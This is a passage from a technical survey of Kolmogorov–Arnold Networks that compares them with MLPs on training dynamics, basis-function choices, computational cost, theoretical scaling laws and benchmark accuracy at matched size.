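PowerMLP lacks the separate curve that a KAN has on each connection. Qiu and colleagues still used it to find which of 17 measurements of a knot help predict another of its properties. They trained a separate network on each measurement and compared the accuracies, and three measurements stood out. Finding the relevant variables, one of the proposed uses of KANs, therefore does not always require a network with readable parts.

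### The same functions, but different training

The main defence of KANs is that they train differently from MLPs, even though the two forms are equivalent. Wang and colleagues conclude that KANs and MLPs represent similar classes of functions but "differ significantly in terms of their training dynamics". This is because gradient descent adjusts individual parameters, and the same change to a curve can be easy to make with one set of parameters and difficult with another.

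Raising a triangle-based curve near 0 requires changing one spline coefficient. Making the same local change with ReLU weights requires changing three of them in the exact proportions 1, −2, 1. Changing only one of these weights bends the curve at one point and shifts everything to the right of it.

Actor and colleagues use a matrix A to convert an edge's spline coefficients C into its ReLU weights, W = AᵀC. A gradient step on C has the same effect as a step on W with the gradient multiplied by AᵀA. Southworth and colleagues show that AᵀA amplifies wiggly changes far more than smooth ones. With ten grid points and quadratic splines, the difference is about a millionfold. This uneven amplification offsets the ReLU form's tendency to learn smooth shapes first, known as spectral bias.

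Actor and colleagues tested the effect by training the same [2,5,1] network in both forms on a function with sharp corners. The two versions could represent the same functions and had the same number of parameters. The errors below are mean squared errors, averaged over five random starts.

| Grid | Parameters | ReLU weights | Spline coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 55 | 0.011 | 0.0017 |
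| Fine | 230 | 1.35 | 0.0025 |
| Coarse, then refined in steps | 230 | 0.011 | 0.00004 |

Refining the grid keeps what the network has learned, because a spline on a coarse grid can be rewritten exactly on a finer one that contains the same grid points. Further training then adds detail with splines but brings almost no improvement with ReLUs. Southworth and colleagues explain that, in the ReLU form, training on the fine grid mostly revisits the smooth shapes the coarse network had already learned.

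This is strong evidence that the choice of parameters matters, since nothing else differed. But the ReLU version in this test was an unusual MLP with fixed shifts. An ordinary MLP with 120 parameters reached an error of 0.0010, lower than the spline KAN's on either fixed grid without refinement. With stepwise refinement, the KAN clearly beat the MLP. It also did so when training could move the grid points, which reduced its error to 0.0002 with 110 parameters.

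### Where readability could come from

Noorizadegan and colleagues call KANs and MLPs formally equivalent under mild assumptions. If a KAN and an MLP compute the same function, any difference in readability must come from how each network represents the function, from its size and sparsity, or from the solution that training finds.

Schoots and colleagues suggest training a ReLU network and translating it into a KAN to gain interpretability, but this changes only how the network is presented, and the result, as with Ismailov's construction, is no easier to understand than the MLP. Plotting a later layer that connects 100 nodes to 100 others would give 10,000 copies of the ReLU that differ mainly in slope, and those slopes are already in the MLP's weight matrix.

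Small size helps interpretability more, and learned curves can make a network smaller. A KAN of shape [2,1,1] can represent exp(sin(πx)+y²) with three curves: a sine, a parabola and an exponential. A ReLU network needs several units to approximate each curve, and a person would have to combine those units to recognise the sine.

But a KAN does not reach this compact form automatically. Liu and colleagues varied the training settings on this same function and found many duplicate curves when they left out the entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use few edges. Some random starts also produced a larger network than necessary, and when the grid was too coarse, the network used several curves in place of one. Sparsity penalties and pruning also work on MLPs, so a fair test of the design has to compare a sparse KAN with an equally sparse MLP.

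Training could favour readable solutions, but Actor, Southworth and their colleagues measured error and speed, not whether anyone can understand the curves. The effect they found could even make the curves harder to read, because a network that learns fine detail easily also fits noise easily. Wang and colleagues report that KANs tend to overfit and that the current method of refining their grids can produce oscillations when data are scarce. A KAN trained on noisy data from a parabola may then learn a wavy curve that fits the training data better but is harder to recognise.

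## What does the choice of basis function change?

Each edge function in a KAN is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, which do not have to be B-splines. Researchers have tried dozens of other families, mostly to make KANs faster. The choice also affects how well the network trains and how much a person can learn from its curves.

### Why B-splines are slow on graphics processors

Graphics processors get their speed from working on many numbers at once. B-splines suit them badly because of the recursive formula that Qiu and colleagues blamed for the slowness of KANs. Written out, this Cox–de Boor formula is:

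B_{i,k}(x) = (x − t_i)/(t_{i+k} − t_i) · B_{i,k−1}(x) + (t_{i+k+1} − x)/(t_{i+k+1} − t_{i+1}) · B_{i+1,k−1}(x)

The t_i are the grid points, and a bump of degree 0 is a box that equals 1 on one interval and 0 elsewhere. With G=5 and k=3, the program starts from 11 boxes and combines neighbours into 10 triangles, then 9 quadratic bumps, then 8 cubic ones. Each stage can start only after the previous one finishes. Many of the computed values are also zero, since at most four cubic bumps are nonzero at any point.

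*Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives the number of arithmetic operations for one edge as 9k(G+1.5k) + 2G − 2.5k + 3. That is 204 for G=3 and k=3, the case mentioned in the previous section, and 262 for G=5 and k=3. An edge in an MLP takes two operations.

These counts assume that the program evaluates the bumps separately on every edge. PyKAN, the original software of Liu and colleagues, did this by copying each input once for every output. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs and a batch of 1,024 examples, this turns 102,400 input values into 10.24 million. With eight bumps for each copy, the processor stores and moves about 82 million numbers. Most of this is unnecessary, because all edges leaving a node receive the same value and, if they share a grid, need the same bump values.

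### How EfficientKAN reorganises the computation

EfficientKAN, a rewrite that GitHub user Blealtan began in May 2024, evaluates the bumps once per input. It then multiplies all the bump values by a single matrix of coefficients, which is the feature form of a KAN layer described in the previous section. The silu terms use a separate matrix multiplication.

Leaving silu aside, a layer of 100 by 100 edges with G=3 and k=3 needs about 2 million operations when every edge evaluates its own bumps. With shared bumps, it needs at most 20,400 to evaluate them and 120,000 to apply the coefficients. An MLP layer of the same shape needs 20,000, so sharing reduces the KAN's arithmetic from about a hundred times the MLP's to about seven times. The figure of 204 is therefore due more to an early program than to KANs themselves. PyKAN adopted the same shortcut in June 2024, according to Hoever and Schiele,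 but papers from 2026 still cite the figure.

With this shortcut, EfficientKAN computes only the sums that arrive at the nodes, not the output of each edge, so it can't use PyKAN's sparsity penalty, which measures the average size of each edge's output over the data and drives weak edges toward zero. EfficientKAN penalises the coefficients instead. A coefficient in a region without data is therefore penalised as much as one in a region with many data points, even though it has no effect on any output. EfficientKAN also leaves out grid refinement during training.

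### The main families

Other researchers replaced the B-splines. The table gives the most common alternatives. A local basis function affects the curve only near one point, while a global one affects it everywhere.

| Basis | Edge function | Reach | Main difficulty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-spline | Σ c_m B_m(x) | Local | Values drift off the grid |
| Gaussian | Σ w_i exp(−((x−c_i)/h)²) | Local in practice | Sensitive to the width h |
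| Chebyshev | Σ c_k T_k(tanh x) | Global | Unstable in deep networks |
| Fourier | Σ (a_k cos kx + b_k sin kx) | Global | Fixed frequencies |
| Wavelet | Σ c_j ψ((x−u_j)/s_j) | Local | Depends on the wavelet and scales chosen |
| Rational | P(x)/Q(x) | Global | Division by values near zero |

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks are Radial Basis Function Networks*, Li (2024) observed that a cubic B-spline bump looks almost like a Gaussian bell curve. Li's program, FastKAN, uses Gaussians with evenly spaced, fixed centres, so it computes each basis function with one exponential instead of the recursion used for B-splines. On an Nvidia V100, FastKAN ran a layer of 100 by 100 edges 3.33 times as fast as EfficientKAN. When Li included the backward pass, which computes the gradients for training, FastKAN was 1.25 times as fast.

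Hoever and Schiele compared the programs on an ordinary processor, using a small network that predicts California house prices. PyKAN took 206 milliseconds, EfficientKAN 142 and FastKAN 41, and their errors differed by less than 2%. Removing the silu term from a Gaussian KAN cut the time by about another fifth without increasing the error.

Gaussian bases require a careful choice of the width h. If h equals the spacing of the centres, each Gaussian falls to 0.37 at its neighbour's centre. If h is five times the spacing, it falls only to 0.96, so neighbouring Gaussians are almost identical and their weights are hard to determine separately in training. If h is a fifth of the spacing, each Gaussian drops nearly to zero between centres. *Making Gaussian Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Reliable and Accurate* (2026) points out that a recent comparison of several bases fixed the width in advance. A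 poor result for Gaussians in such a test may be due to the width rather than the basis.

FastKAN also drops the adjustable grid. It keeps values in range with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their spread. This makes the curves harder to interpret. If a layer receives 1, 2 and 3, normalisation turns the 2 into 0, but if the third value rises to 6, the same 2 becomes −0.46. The network then evaluates the second input's curve at a different point, so the curve no longer describes the effect of that input alone.

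**Chebyshev polynomials** need no grid. The first two are T_0 = 1 and T_1 = z, and each later one is T_k = 2z·T_{k−1} − T_{k−2}. An edge of degree 3 has four coefficients, half as many as a cubic spline with five intervals. The polynomials stay between −1 and 1 when z does, but they grow quickly outside that range. For example, T_8(2) is 18,817. Programs therefore first pass each input through tanh, which maps it to a value between −1 and 1.

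Tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, so very little of the training signal gets through. At x = 3, its slope is about 0.01. Noorizadegan and colleagues also report that deep Chebyshev networks often become unstable because the variance of the values grows from layer to layer. Remedies include a second tanh between layers and initial weights that keep the variance constant.

Azarpour and Kazemi (2026), in *SW-KAN*, use Stieltjes–Wigert polynomials as the basis. These are defined for positive numbers, so each input is first mapped to that range with e^(tanh x). They argue that this reduces saturation, but the mapping still contains tanh, and its slope is only about 0.03 at x = 3 and 0.004 at x = −3. Their network reached 98.24% on MNIST and beat 18 other polynomial KANs, but this is little better than the 98.2% that the B-spline KAN of Liu and colleagues had already reached. Noorizadegan and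 colleagues cite a broader comparison by Farea and Celebi, in which the best basis varied with the equation being solved.

**Fourier series.** With K frequencies, each edge has 2K coefficients, and the program computes K sines and K cosines per input. This works well for periodic data, but the curve repeats every 2π, so it cannot follow a steady trend for longer than one period. The frequencies are also fixed whole numbers. Kolmogorov–Arnold–Fourier networks learn the frequencies instead. But in the formula Noorizadegan and colleagues give for them, each cosine acts on a weighted sum of all the inputs, as in an MLP, so the edges no longer have separate curves.

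**Wavelets.** A wavelet is a short ripple that dies away on both sides, such as the "Mexican hat" (1−t²)e^(−t²/2). Training can adjust its position u and scale s, so one edge may need only three parameters: u, s and a weight. The saving in parameters does not carry over to computing time if every edge has its own position and scale, because edges leaving the same node then need different values and the program cannot share them as EfficientKAN does. Bayeh, Sadaoui and Mouhoub (2026) write in *TruKAN* that performance depends heavily on the choice of wavelet and range of scales.

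**Rational functions.** These are ratios of two polynomials. They can bend sharply with few coefficients, but they blow up where the denominator reaches zero. Yang and Wang prevent this with the form

F(x) = (a_0 + a_1x + … + a_mx^m) / (1 + |b_1x + … + b_nx^n|)

whose denominator is never below 1. With m=5 and n=4, evaluating F takes 21 operations. The exact position of the absolute value matters. Alves and Vicente threw out all their early results on rational layers because the program had taken the absolute value of each term separately. For b_1 = 1 and b_2 = −1, the correct denominator at x = 1 is 1, while the faulty one is 3.

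Yang and Wang save more by dividing the inputs of a layer into g groups. All edges from a group share one rational function, and each edge keeps only its own scaling factor. The layer then computes a few curves and multiplies the results by a weight matrix, which takes almost the same amount of arithmetic as an MLP. They designed it to replace the MLP in transformers, the networks behind most language models.

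### Equal arithmetic, unequal time

A low operation count does not guarantee speed. In July 2026, Alves and Vicente timed feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They compared an ordinary MLP with a degree-3 Chebyshev version that shared its curves within eight groups. Both contain the same two large matrix multiplications, and the Chebyshev version needs less than 1% more operations in total.

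| Hardware | MLP | Chebyshev | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Pro | 2.14 ms | 20.06 ms | 9.2 times |
| Nvidia RTX A6000 | 0.60 ms | 3.32 ms | 5.5 times |

The rounded times for the M4 Pro give a ratio closer to 9.4. On the A6000, a grouped rational layer was 4.5 times slower than the MLP.

On the M4 Pro, matrix multiplications took 2.03 of the Chebyshev layer's 20 milliseconds, about as long as the whole MLP layer. Evaluating the polynomials took nearly all the rest. The program rearranges the values into groups, runs the recurrence and combines the results in separate steps. Starting each step on the processor, reading its numbers from memory and writing them back takes much longer than the arithmetic. An MLP's activation function is a single step, and chip makers provide optimised code for it. Automatic compilation, which merges some of the steps, halved the Chebyshev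 layer's time but left it 4.6 times slower than the MLP. Alves and Vicente conclude that only a hand-written program that does everything in one pass could close the gap.

Their B-spline KAN supports this explanation. Its feed-forward layers needed about a quarter fewer operations than the MLP's because they left out the usual widening of the middle layer, but the full training run took 1,085 seconds, compared with 562 for the MLP. The Chebyshev model took 1,246 seconds and the rational one 826. The slowdown over a whole training run was therefore about twofold, much less than in the isolated layer.

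Sharing curves can even create a bottleneck. Raffel and Chen (2026), in *FlashKAT*, found that transformers with grouped rational layers trained 102 to 123 times more slowly than ordinary ones of the same size, despite similar operation counts. Repeating the arithmetic eight times did not change the running time. The delay came from the backward pass. In their test, about 155 million values contributed to the gradients of just 80 shared coefficients, and the processor had to add these contributions to the same few places in memory one after another. Summing them first in fast local memory made training up to 86.5 times faster. Much of the slowness of KAN variants is therefore an engineering problem, as Liu and colleagues suspected, but each basis needs its own solution.

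### What happens to readability

The choice of basis function affects what the stored parameters mean, how much of a curve changes when one parameter is edited, and which shapes an edge can take. It doesn't affect how a given curve looks when plotted.

B-spline coefficients roughly trace the curve, so raising the coefficients in one region raises the curve there. Gaussian weights work similarly but need rescaling, because setting every weight to 1 gives a curve with a height of about 1.8 when the Gaussians' width equals their spacing.

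Each Chebyshev coefficient measures how much of one polynomial the curve contains. Raising c_2 by 0.1 lowers the curve by 0.1 at x = 0 and raises it by almost 0.1 at both ends, so a local correction requires changing several coefficients together. The tanh also makes every Chebyshev edge level off for large inputs. A linear relationship therefore looks like an S over a wide enough range, and a person looking for simple formulas has to allow for this.

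A Fourier coefficient has a clear meaning if the data are periodic, such as the strength of a daily cycle. A wavelet's position and scale are also easy to interpret, but an edge with a single wavelet always has the same basic shape, so the network has to combine several edges to represent a logarithm or a parabola. A rational function's coefficients are the hardest to interpret because each one's effect depends on all the others. The absolute value in the denominator can also create a corner in the curve at x = 0 that is unrelated to the data.

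Some researchers claim that their variants are more readable than the original KAN. Bayeh and colleagues say this of TruKAN, which uses truncated powers, the shifted powers of ReLU described in the previous section. Together with ordinary polynomials, these produce the same curves as B-splines, so TruKAN's plots cannot be clearer than the original's. Its coefficients are arguably harder to use because, unlike B-spline coefficients, each can affect more than a local part of the curve. The paper supports the design with measurements of accuracy, training time and memory, which do not show whether people understand the curves better.

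Grouping has a larger effect than any change of basis. Between two layers of 768 nodes, a standard KAN has 589,824 edge functions, while a grouped layer with eight groups has eight. Those eight functions are quick to inspect, but they no longer show how a particular input affects a particular output, because that information is now in the weight matrix. Yang and Wang call their layer "a specialized MLP". It closely resembles the learnable activation networks that Liu and colleagues found much harder to read than KANs.

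## Does the error fall faster as the network grows?

A spline follows a smooth curve more closely as its grid gets finer. With cubic pieces, doubling the number of intervals cuts the error to about a sixteenth. Liu and colleagues claimed that the error of a whole KAN falls at this rate, however many inputs it has.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that some KAN equals the function f exactly, and that each of its edge functions has k+1 continuous derivatives. Theorem 2.1 of Liu and colleagues states that splines of degree k on G intervals can replace these edge functions with an error of at most

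C·G^(−k−1)

at every point of the input range. The constant C depends on f and on how the KAN represents it, but not on G. The theorem also covers derivatives of f, and each one costs a power of G. With cubic splines, the error in the slope therefore falls as G^(−3).

The proof replaces the exact curves with splines one layer at a time, starting with the last. By standard spline theory, each replacement adds an error of order G^(−k−1), which the later layers can enlarge only by a limited factor. Adding up the errors from all layers gives the bound.

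For example, a [2,1,1] KAN represents exp(sin(πx)+y²) exactly. Replacing the exponential with a spline adds a small error to the output. Replacing the sine and the parabola with splines adds a small error at the hidden node, and the exponential multiplies that error by its slope. For x and y between −1 and 1, that slope is at most e², or about 7.4. In a deeper network such factors multiply, and they all contribute to C.

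If the shape of the network stays fixed, the number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to G, which gives the scaling exponent α = k+1 from the first section. Other classes of function have lower exponents. The table is for functions with 100 inputs and four continuous derivatives.

| What f is assumed to be | α | Growth in parameters for a sixteenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth function | 4/100 | About 10³⁰ times |
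| Built from smooth functions of two variables | 4/2 | 4 times |
| Built from smooth functions of one variable and addition | 4 | 2 times |

The top row shows the curse of dimensionality, in which the network size needed for a given error grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For d inputs, the exponent in that row is (k+1)/d. Each row makes a stronger assumption about the target function than the one above it, so much of the improvement comes from restricting the functions considered.

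The theorem guarantees that good splines exist if the function has a smooth KAN representation. Some smooth functions have no finite one (see the section on the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem). Even when one exists, the user has to choose a network shape that can express it, and training has to find it.

The curse of dimensionality can also enter through the constant C. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that C will depend on the number of inputs, but leave the form of that dependence to future work. If C doubled with each additional input, the exponent for a cubic KAN would still be 4, but a network with 100 more inputs would need a grid 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as fine to keep the same error bound.

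### Refining the grid

Grid refinement lets a KAN grow without starting its training again, whereas researchers usually train a larger MLP from scratch. For each edge, the program fits a spline on a finer grid to the curve that the edge has already learned. It chooses the new coefficients c′ to minimise the average over the data of

(Σ_j c′_j B′_j(x) − Σ_i c_i B_i(x))²

where B and B′ are the old and new bumps. Going from 5 to 10 intervals raises the number of coefficients per edge from 8 to 13.

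Liu and colleagues tried this on exp(sin(πx)+y²) with 1,000 training points and a [2,5,1] KAN. They started with a grid of 3 intervals and refined it every 200 steps until it had 1,000 intervals. The training error dropped after each refinement except the last, when the optimiser stopped making progress. The test error fell at first and then rose, because the finer splines began to overfit the training points.

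The researchers expected test error to start rising once the network had as many parameters as data points. With 1,000 data points, 15 edges and about G parameters per edge, where G is the number of grid intervals, that happens at G = 1000/15, or about 67. The best grid in the experiment had about 50 intervals. A [2,1,1] KAN has only three edges, so it could use finer grids before overfitting, and it reached a lower test error. Knowing the right shape therefore improves accuracy as well as readability.

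For the [2,1,1] KAN, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) on test data fell roughly as G^(−3) instead of the theorem's G^(−4), so doubling the grid cut the error about eightfold instead of sixteenfold. Liu and colleagues found that a few points had much larger errors than the rest, probably because of boundary effects, and that the median error fell at close to G^(−4). But the theorem's bound holds at every point, including those near the boundary, so splines that achieve the faster rate there exist, but training did not produce them.

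A later measurement shows a larger shortfall. *FI-KAN* (2026), which proposes fractal edge functions for rough data, also tests a standard KAN on a smooth target, using grids of 3 to 20 intervals. The KAN's mean squared error fell with an exponent of 3.21 in the number of parameters, so its RMSE fell with half that exponent, about 1.6.

### Five functions with known structure

To test the predicted α of 4, Liu and colleagues chose five functions that they knew had smooth KAN representations.

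| Function | Inputs | KAN shape | 4/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| J₀(20x), a Bessel function | 1 | [1,1] | 4 |
| exp(sin(πx)+y²) | 2 | [2,1,1] | 2 |
| xy | 2 | [2,2,1] | 2 |
| exp(average of sin²(πx_i/2)) | 100 | [100,1,1] | 0.04 |
| exp(½[sin(π(x₁²+x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃²+x₄²))]) | 4 | [4,4,2,1] | 1 |

"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" compares KANs with grids of 3 to 1,000 intervals to MLPs of various sizes, all trained with the same optimiser. The KANs' errors fell at nearly the predicted rate. The MLPs struggled to match even the 4/d rate and soon stopped improving. The gap was widest for the function with 100 inputs.

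Liu and colleagues fairly call this experiment a sanity check. The Bessel function has one input, so its KAN is just a spline, and the result confirms standard spline theory. Cubic splines can represent xy exactly on any grid, so that function cannot be used to test the exponent. The function with 100 inputs adds up 100 separate curves and applies one more to the total, which is the structure built into a KAN. The experiment shows that training can come close to the theorem's rate when the assumptions hold and the user knows which network shape to use.

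### Functions with unknown structure

Liu and colleagues also ran a harder test on 15 special functions of two variables from mathematics and physics, such as elliptic integrals and Bessel functions of variable order. They did not know whether these functions had compact KAN representations. They tried KANs of width 5 with two to six layers, with and without pruning, and MLPs of width 5 or 100 at the same depths.

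The best KAN had a lower test error than the best MLP on all 15 functions. The MLP's RMSE was typically about five times the KAN's, but the ratio ranged from 1.2 for one Bessel function to about 330 for a Legendre function. These results are better evidence than those from the five chosen functions, because nobody supplied the network's shape. But five of the 15 are spherical harmonics, which are products of a function of one angle and a function of the other, a structure that also suits KANs. Liu and colleagues compared accuracy at different network sizes here but did not report exponents.

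In the Poisson experiment, the networks had to find a function u that satisfies u_xx + u_yy = f inside a square and equals zero on the square's edge. Training penalised violations of the equation at 10,000 interior points and of the edge condition at 800 boundary points. The KAN reached about a hundredth of the MLP's mean squared error with about a hundredth of the parameters.

Liu and colleagues describe the KAN as 100 times more accurate, but in RMSE, the measure they use for scaling laws, the difference is tenfold. The true solution was sin(πx)·sin(πy²), which a [2,2,1] KAN can represent exactly with sines and squares, using the identity for products from the first section. The test therefore again used a function that meets the theorem's assumptions. It supports the claim for solutions of this kind but provides little evidence about equations whose solutions have no such formula.

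### Does a KAN beat the curse of dimensionality?

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that KANs beat the curse of dimensionality when the theorem's assumption holds. Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, object that this claim "lacks rigorous mathematical proof". The objection goes too far as a criticism of Theorem 2.1, which has a proof. It is fair if beating the curse means approximating every function in a broad class, such as all functions with a given number of derivatives, with a network of reasonable size.

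Liu and colleagues had already conceded that no method can do that. Wang's 2026 thesis repeats the ICLR version's warning that the scaling law rests on a strong assumption. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how often functions have smooth, compact representations.

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, put a number on the worst case. They consider all functions of d inputs whose derivatives up to order n are at most 1 in size. If one spline KAN architecture can approximate each of these to within ε, with coefficients that may differ from function to function, it needs at least

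c·(ε₀/ε)^(d/4n)

parameters, where neither c nor ε₀ depends on d. For n = 4 and an error sixteen times smaller than ε₀, this is c·2^(d/4), so every 40 additional inputs multiply the minimum by about a thousand.

The proof divides the input cube into N^d small cubes and places a smooth bump in any selection of them. A network that can approximate all the resulting functions must be able to produce every pattern of bumps and gaps. An MLP with W parameters can do this for at most about W² cubes, so W must grow at least as fast as N^(d/2). Ni and colleagues then get a bound for KANs by converting them into MLPs, which at most squares the number of parameters, up to a constant. The result holds for any depth, but it doesn't cover KANs that include the silu term or use other basis functions.

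Wang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error for a broad class of functions, those with s derivatives and d inputs. The error of very deep KANs can fall as (number of parameters)^(−2s/d), which doubles the classical exponent of s/d. With four derivatives and 100 inputs, the exponent is 0.08 instead of 0.04. The proof copies very deep MLPs into KANs with two grid intervals, so MLPs can reach the same rate. The parameters also need more digits as the network grows, which Wang and colleagues say makes the rate unachievable in practice.

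### Can MLPs scale as well?

The middle row of the first table comes from work on MLPs. As Ni and colleagues point out, Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio showed in 2017 that when an MLP's connections match the structure of such a function, the exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. KANs are therefore not the only networks that can escape the curse of dimensionality on well-structured functions.

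Converting KANs into MLPs allows a more direct comparison. If the error of a KAN without silu terms falls with exponent 4, an MLP with cubed ReLUs can copy the KAN and match its error using at most about the square of its number of parameters. The MLP's exponent is therefore at least 2, for any number of inputs. If only non-zero parameters are counted, the conversion by Qiu and colleagues keeps their number the same, so the exponent stays at 4.

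Ni and colleagues did this conversion for four of Liu and colleagues' five functions, leaving out xy. They built KANs directly from the known formulas and turned them into MLPs that computed the same functions but had more parameters in total. MLPs with cubed ReLUs can therefore reach these low errors, so the plateaus of 2024 do not show a limit on what MLPs in general can represent. But Ni and colleagues needed the formulas to build the networks, and a scientist looking for an unknown law does not have one.

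They also trained both kinds of network on sums of terms, where each term applies a curve such as a square or a sine to a weighted sum of s inputs. When s was 1, the KANs had a strong advantage. When each term combined several inputs, the advantage shrank sharply, and MLPs often did better at the smallest sizes. For squares with 16 inputs, the KANs were ahead again at 100,000 parameters. The advantage probably shrank because a KAN has to form each weighted sum from straight-line edges. With G=3 and k=3, a sum of 16 inputs takes 96 coefficients in a KAN and 16 weights in an MLP.

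Training can fall far short of what a network can represent. An MLP with sine activations, for example, can represent the sine targets exactly. For 64 inputs and 64 terms of one input each, setting the weights from the formula gave a mean squared error of 2×10⁻¹³. Training from random weights ended at 0.54, compared with about 1 for always predicting the average. When Ni and colleagues supplied only the direction of each weighted sum, training reached 9×10⁻⁶.

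### Spectral bias

KANs may scale better in practice because they learn fine detail more easily than MLPs, which have the spectral bias described earlier. Wang and colleagues studied this by comparing the curvature of the error along different directions in parameter space. Gradient descent is fast in strongly curved directions and slow in flat ones, so some features take very long to learn when the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is high.

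For a KAN with a single layer and d inputs, they proved that this ratio is at most a constant times d, however fine the grid. The bound excludes directions that leave the output unchanged by raising one curve and lowering another by the same amount. For an MLP with one hidden layer of n ReLUs, the ratio grows as n⁴, so doubling the width makes it 16 times as large. With cubed ReLUs, it grows as n⁸. This may be why the converted MLPs of Ni and colleagues are hard to reach by training, even though they are easy to write down.

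The proof covers only one layer, and Wang and colleagues call their analysis highly simplified, so they also ran experiments with deeper networks. In one experiment, the target was a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 points. KANs with enough layers and grid intervals learned all the frequencies at nearly the same time, within 8,000 steps. Large MLPs still had trouble with the high frequencies after 80,000 steps.

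Another test compared a KAN with an MLP on a one-dimensional Poisson equation whose solution contained a wave of adjustable frequency. The KAN's error hardly changed as the frequency rose from 2 to 32, while the MLP became extremely hard to train at frequencies of 16 and above.

Whether KANs have an advantage depends on the target function. Wang and colleagues also fitted random functions of two to four inputs with adjustable roughness. KANs reached lower training errors than MLPs on the rough functions but higher ones on the smooth functions. This is unexpected given Theorem 2.1, since its fast rate requires smoothness. Ten times as much data reduced the KANs' overfitting on the hardest of these tasks.

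### When data are limited

Theorem 2.1 covers how well the best splines approximate a function, without involving data. With noisy measurements, a finer grid needs more data to determine its coefficients. In *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, Wei Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025) worked out this trade-off for KANs that add up smooth one-variable functions and for some extensions. According to Noorizadegan and colleagues, the mean squared error falls as n^(−2r/(2r+1)) for n data points and functions with r derivatives, the best possible rate. The ideal number of grid intervals grows as n^(1/(2r+1)).

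For r = 4, the ideal grid grows only as n^(1/9). Making it twice as fine cuts the RMSE to a sixteenth but takes 2⁹ = 512 times as much data. The exponent again does not depend on the number of inputs, but the error falls at the rate α = 4 only if the data grow 512-fold each time the grid is made twice as fine, or if the data have no noise.

Liu and colleagues measured how the error changes with the size of the network. *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (Čadež, Lee and Kim, 2026) measured how it changes with the amount of data, using three later KAN variants. On MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, the loss first fell as a power of the amount of data with exponents between 0.4 and 1.5, then more slowly, with exponents between 0.06 and 0.6. In the slower phase, doubling the data reduced the loss by between 4% and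 34%. The MLP in the same study followed a single power law over the range tested.

On a physics task, estimating the parameters of a magnetic material from simulated images, the KANs' mean squared error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 1.28 and 2.59. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by a factor of between 2.4 and 6, and the decline did not slow down. The exponents varied with the task, the KAN variant and the width of the network, so the rate measured on one problem is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

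## Does it beat an ordinary network at equal size and cost?

Scaling laws describe how quickly error shrinks as a network grows. Someone choosing between a KAN and an MLP also needs to know which is more accurate when the two are matched, and that depends on whether they are matched on nodes, parameters, arithmetic or time.

### Four ways to match two networks

A KAN of shape [10,10,1] has 110 edges. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) count nine parameters and 204 arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per edge at G=3 and k=3, compared with one weight and two operations per edge in an MLP. Their count of nine is one more than the total of six coefficients, w_b and w_s. By their count, the KAN has 990 parameters and needs 22,440 operations. The table gives the one-hidden-layer MLP that matches the KAN under each rule, leaving out the constants and activations at the nodes.

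| Held equal | Hidden nodes in the MLP | Weights | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 10 | 110 | 220 |
| Parameters | 90 | 990 | 1,980 |
| FLOPs | 1,020 | 11,220 | 22,440 |

The KAN has nine times as many parameters as an MLP of equal width, but an MLP with equal FLOPs has eleven times as many parameters as the KAN. The size of the FLOP-matched MLP also depends on how the KAN is implemented. If the edges leaving a node share their spline basis values, as in EfficientKAN, the same KAN needs at most about 5,400 operations, and the matching MLP has 245 hidden nodes instead of 1,020.

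Training time depends on software and hardware, so it can't be calculated from the networks' shapes alone. Liu and colleagues found that KANs train about ten times slower than MLPs with the same number of parameters. At that ratio, the MLP with 90 hidden nodes could take ten times as many training steps in the same time, or train from ten random starting points and keep the best result.

### Physics formulas at equal width

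KANs and MLPs performed about equally well when Liu and colleagues tested them on 27 of Feynman's formulas. Every network had the same width of five nodes per layer, and between two and six layers. The researchers tried KAN grids from 3 to 200 intervals and three activation functions for the MLPs, and reported the lowest test error for each kind of network.

The unpruned KAN had the lower error on 13 formulas and the MLP on 14. Pruned KANs beat the MLP on 15. The unpruned KAN's widest lead was fivefold, on nα/(1−nα/3), while the MLP's was 23-fold, on a·sin²(z)/z² with z = (b−c)/2.

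A tie at equal width is a weak result for KANs, since each KAN edge stored between 6 and 203 coefficients while each MLP edge stored one weight. Liu and colleagues suspected that the formulas were too easy. Most of them vary smoothly or in one direction with each variable, whereas the special functions on which KANs had done better often oscillate.

How well the MLP is trained matters as much as the matching rule. *MLP-KAN* (2024), which proposes combining the two networks, includes some of the same formulas. The errors (RMSE) for Newton's law of gravitation are below.

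| | KAN | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, unpruned KAN | 0.0066 | 0.0016 |
| *MLP-KAN* | 0.0049 | 0.0140 |

The KAN's error is similar in both papers, but the MLP's differs almost ninefold, so the MLP's error is a quarter of the KAN's in one paper and three times the KAN's in the other.

### A comparison at equal parameters and equal FLOPs

To correct such mismatches, Yu and colleagues trained KANs and MLPs of many sizes on 28 datasets. They plotted each network's best test result against its number of parameters and again against its FLOPs, then compared the upper edge of the KAN points with that of the MLP points. Except on the formulas, the networks had one or two hidden layers. The MLPs had 32 to 1,024 nodes per hidden layer and the KANs 2 to 16, with grids of 3 to 20 intervals. Hou and colleagues reproduce the averages.

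| Task | Datasets | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data, accuracy | 8 | 86.16% | 85.96% |
| Images, accuracy | 8 | 85.88% | 77.88% |
| Text, accuracy | 2 | 80.45% | 79.95% |
| Audio, accuracy | 2 | 17.74% | 15.49% |
| Formulas, RMSE | 8 | 0.0074 | 0.0012 |

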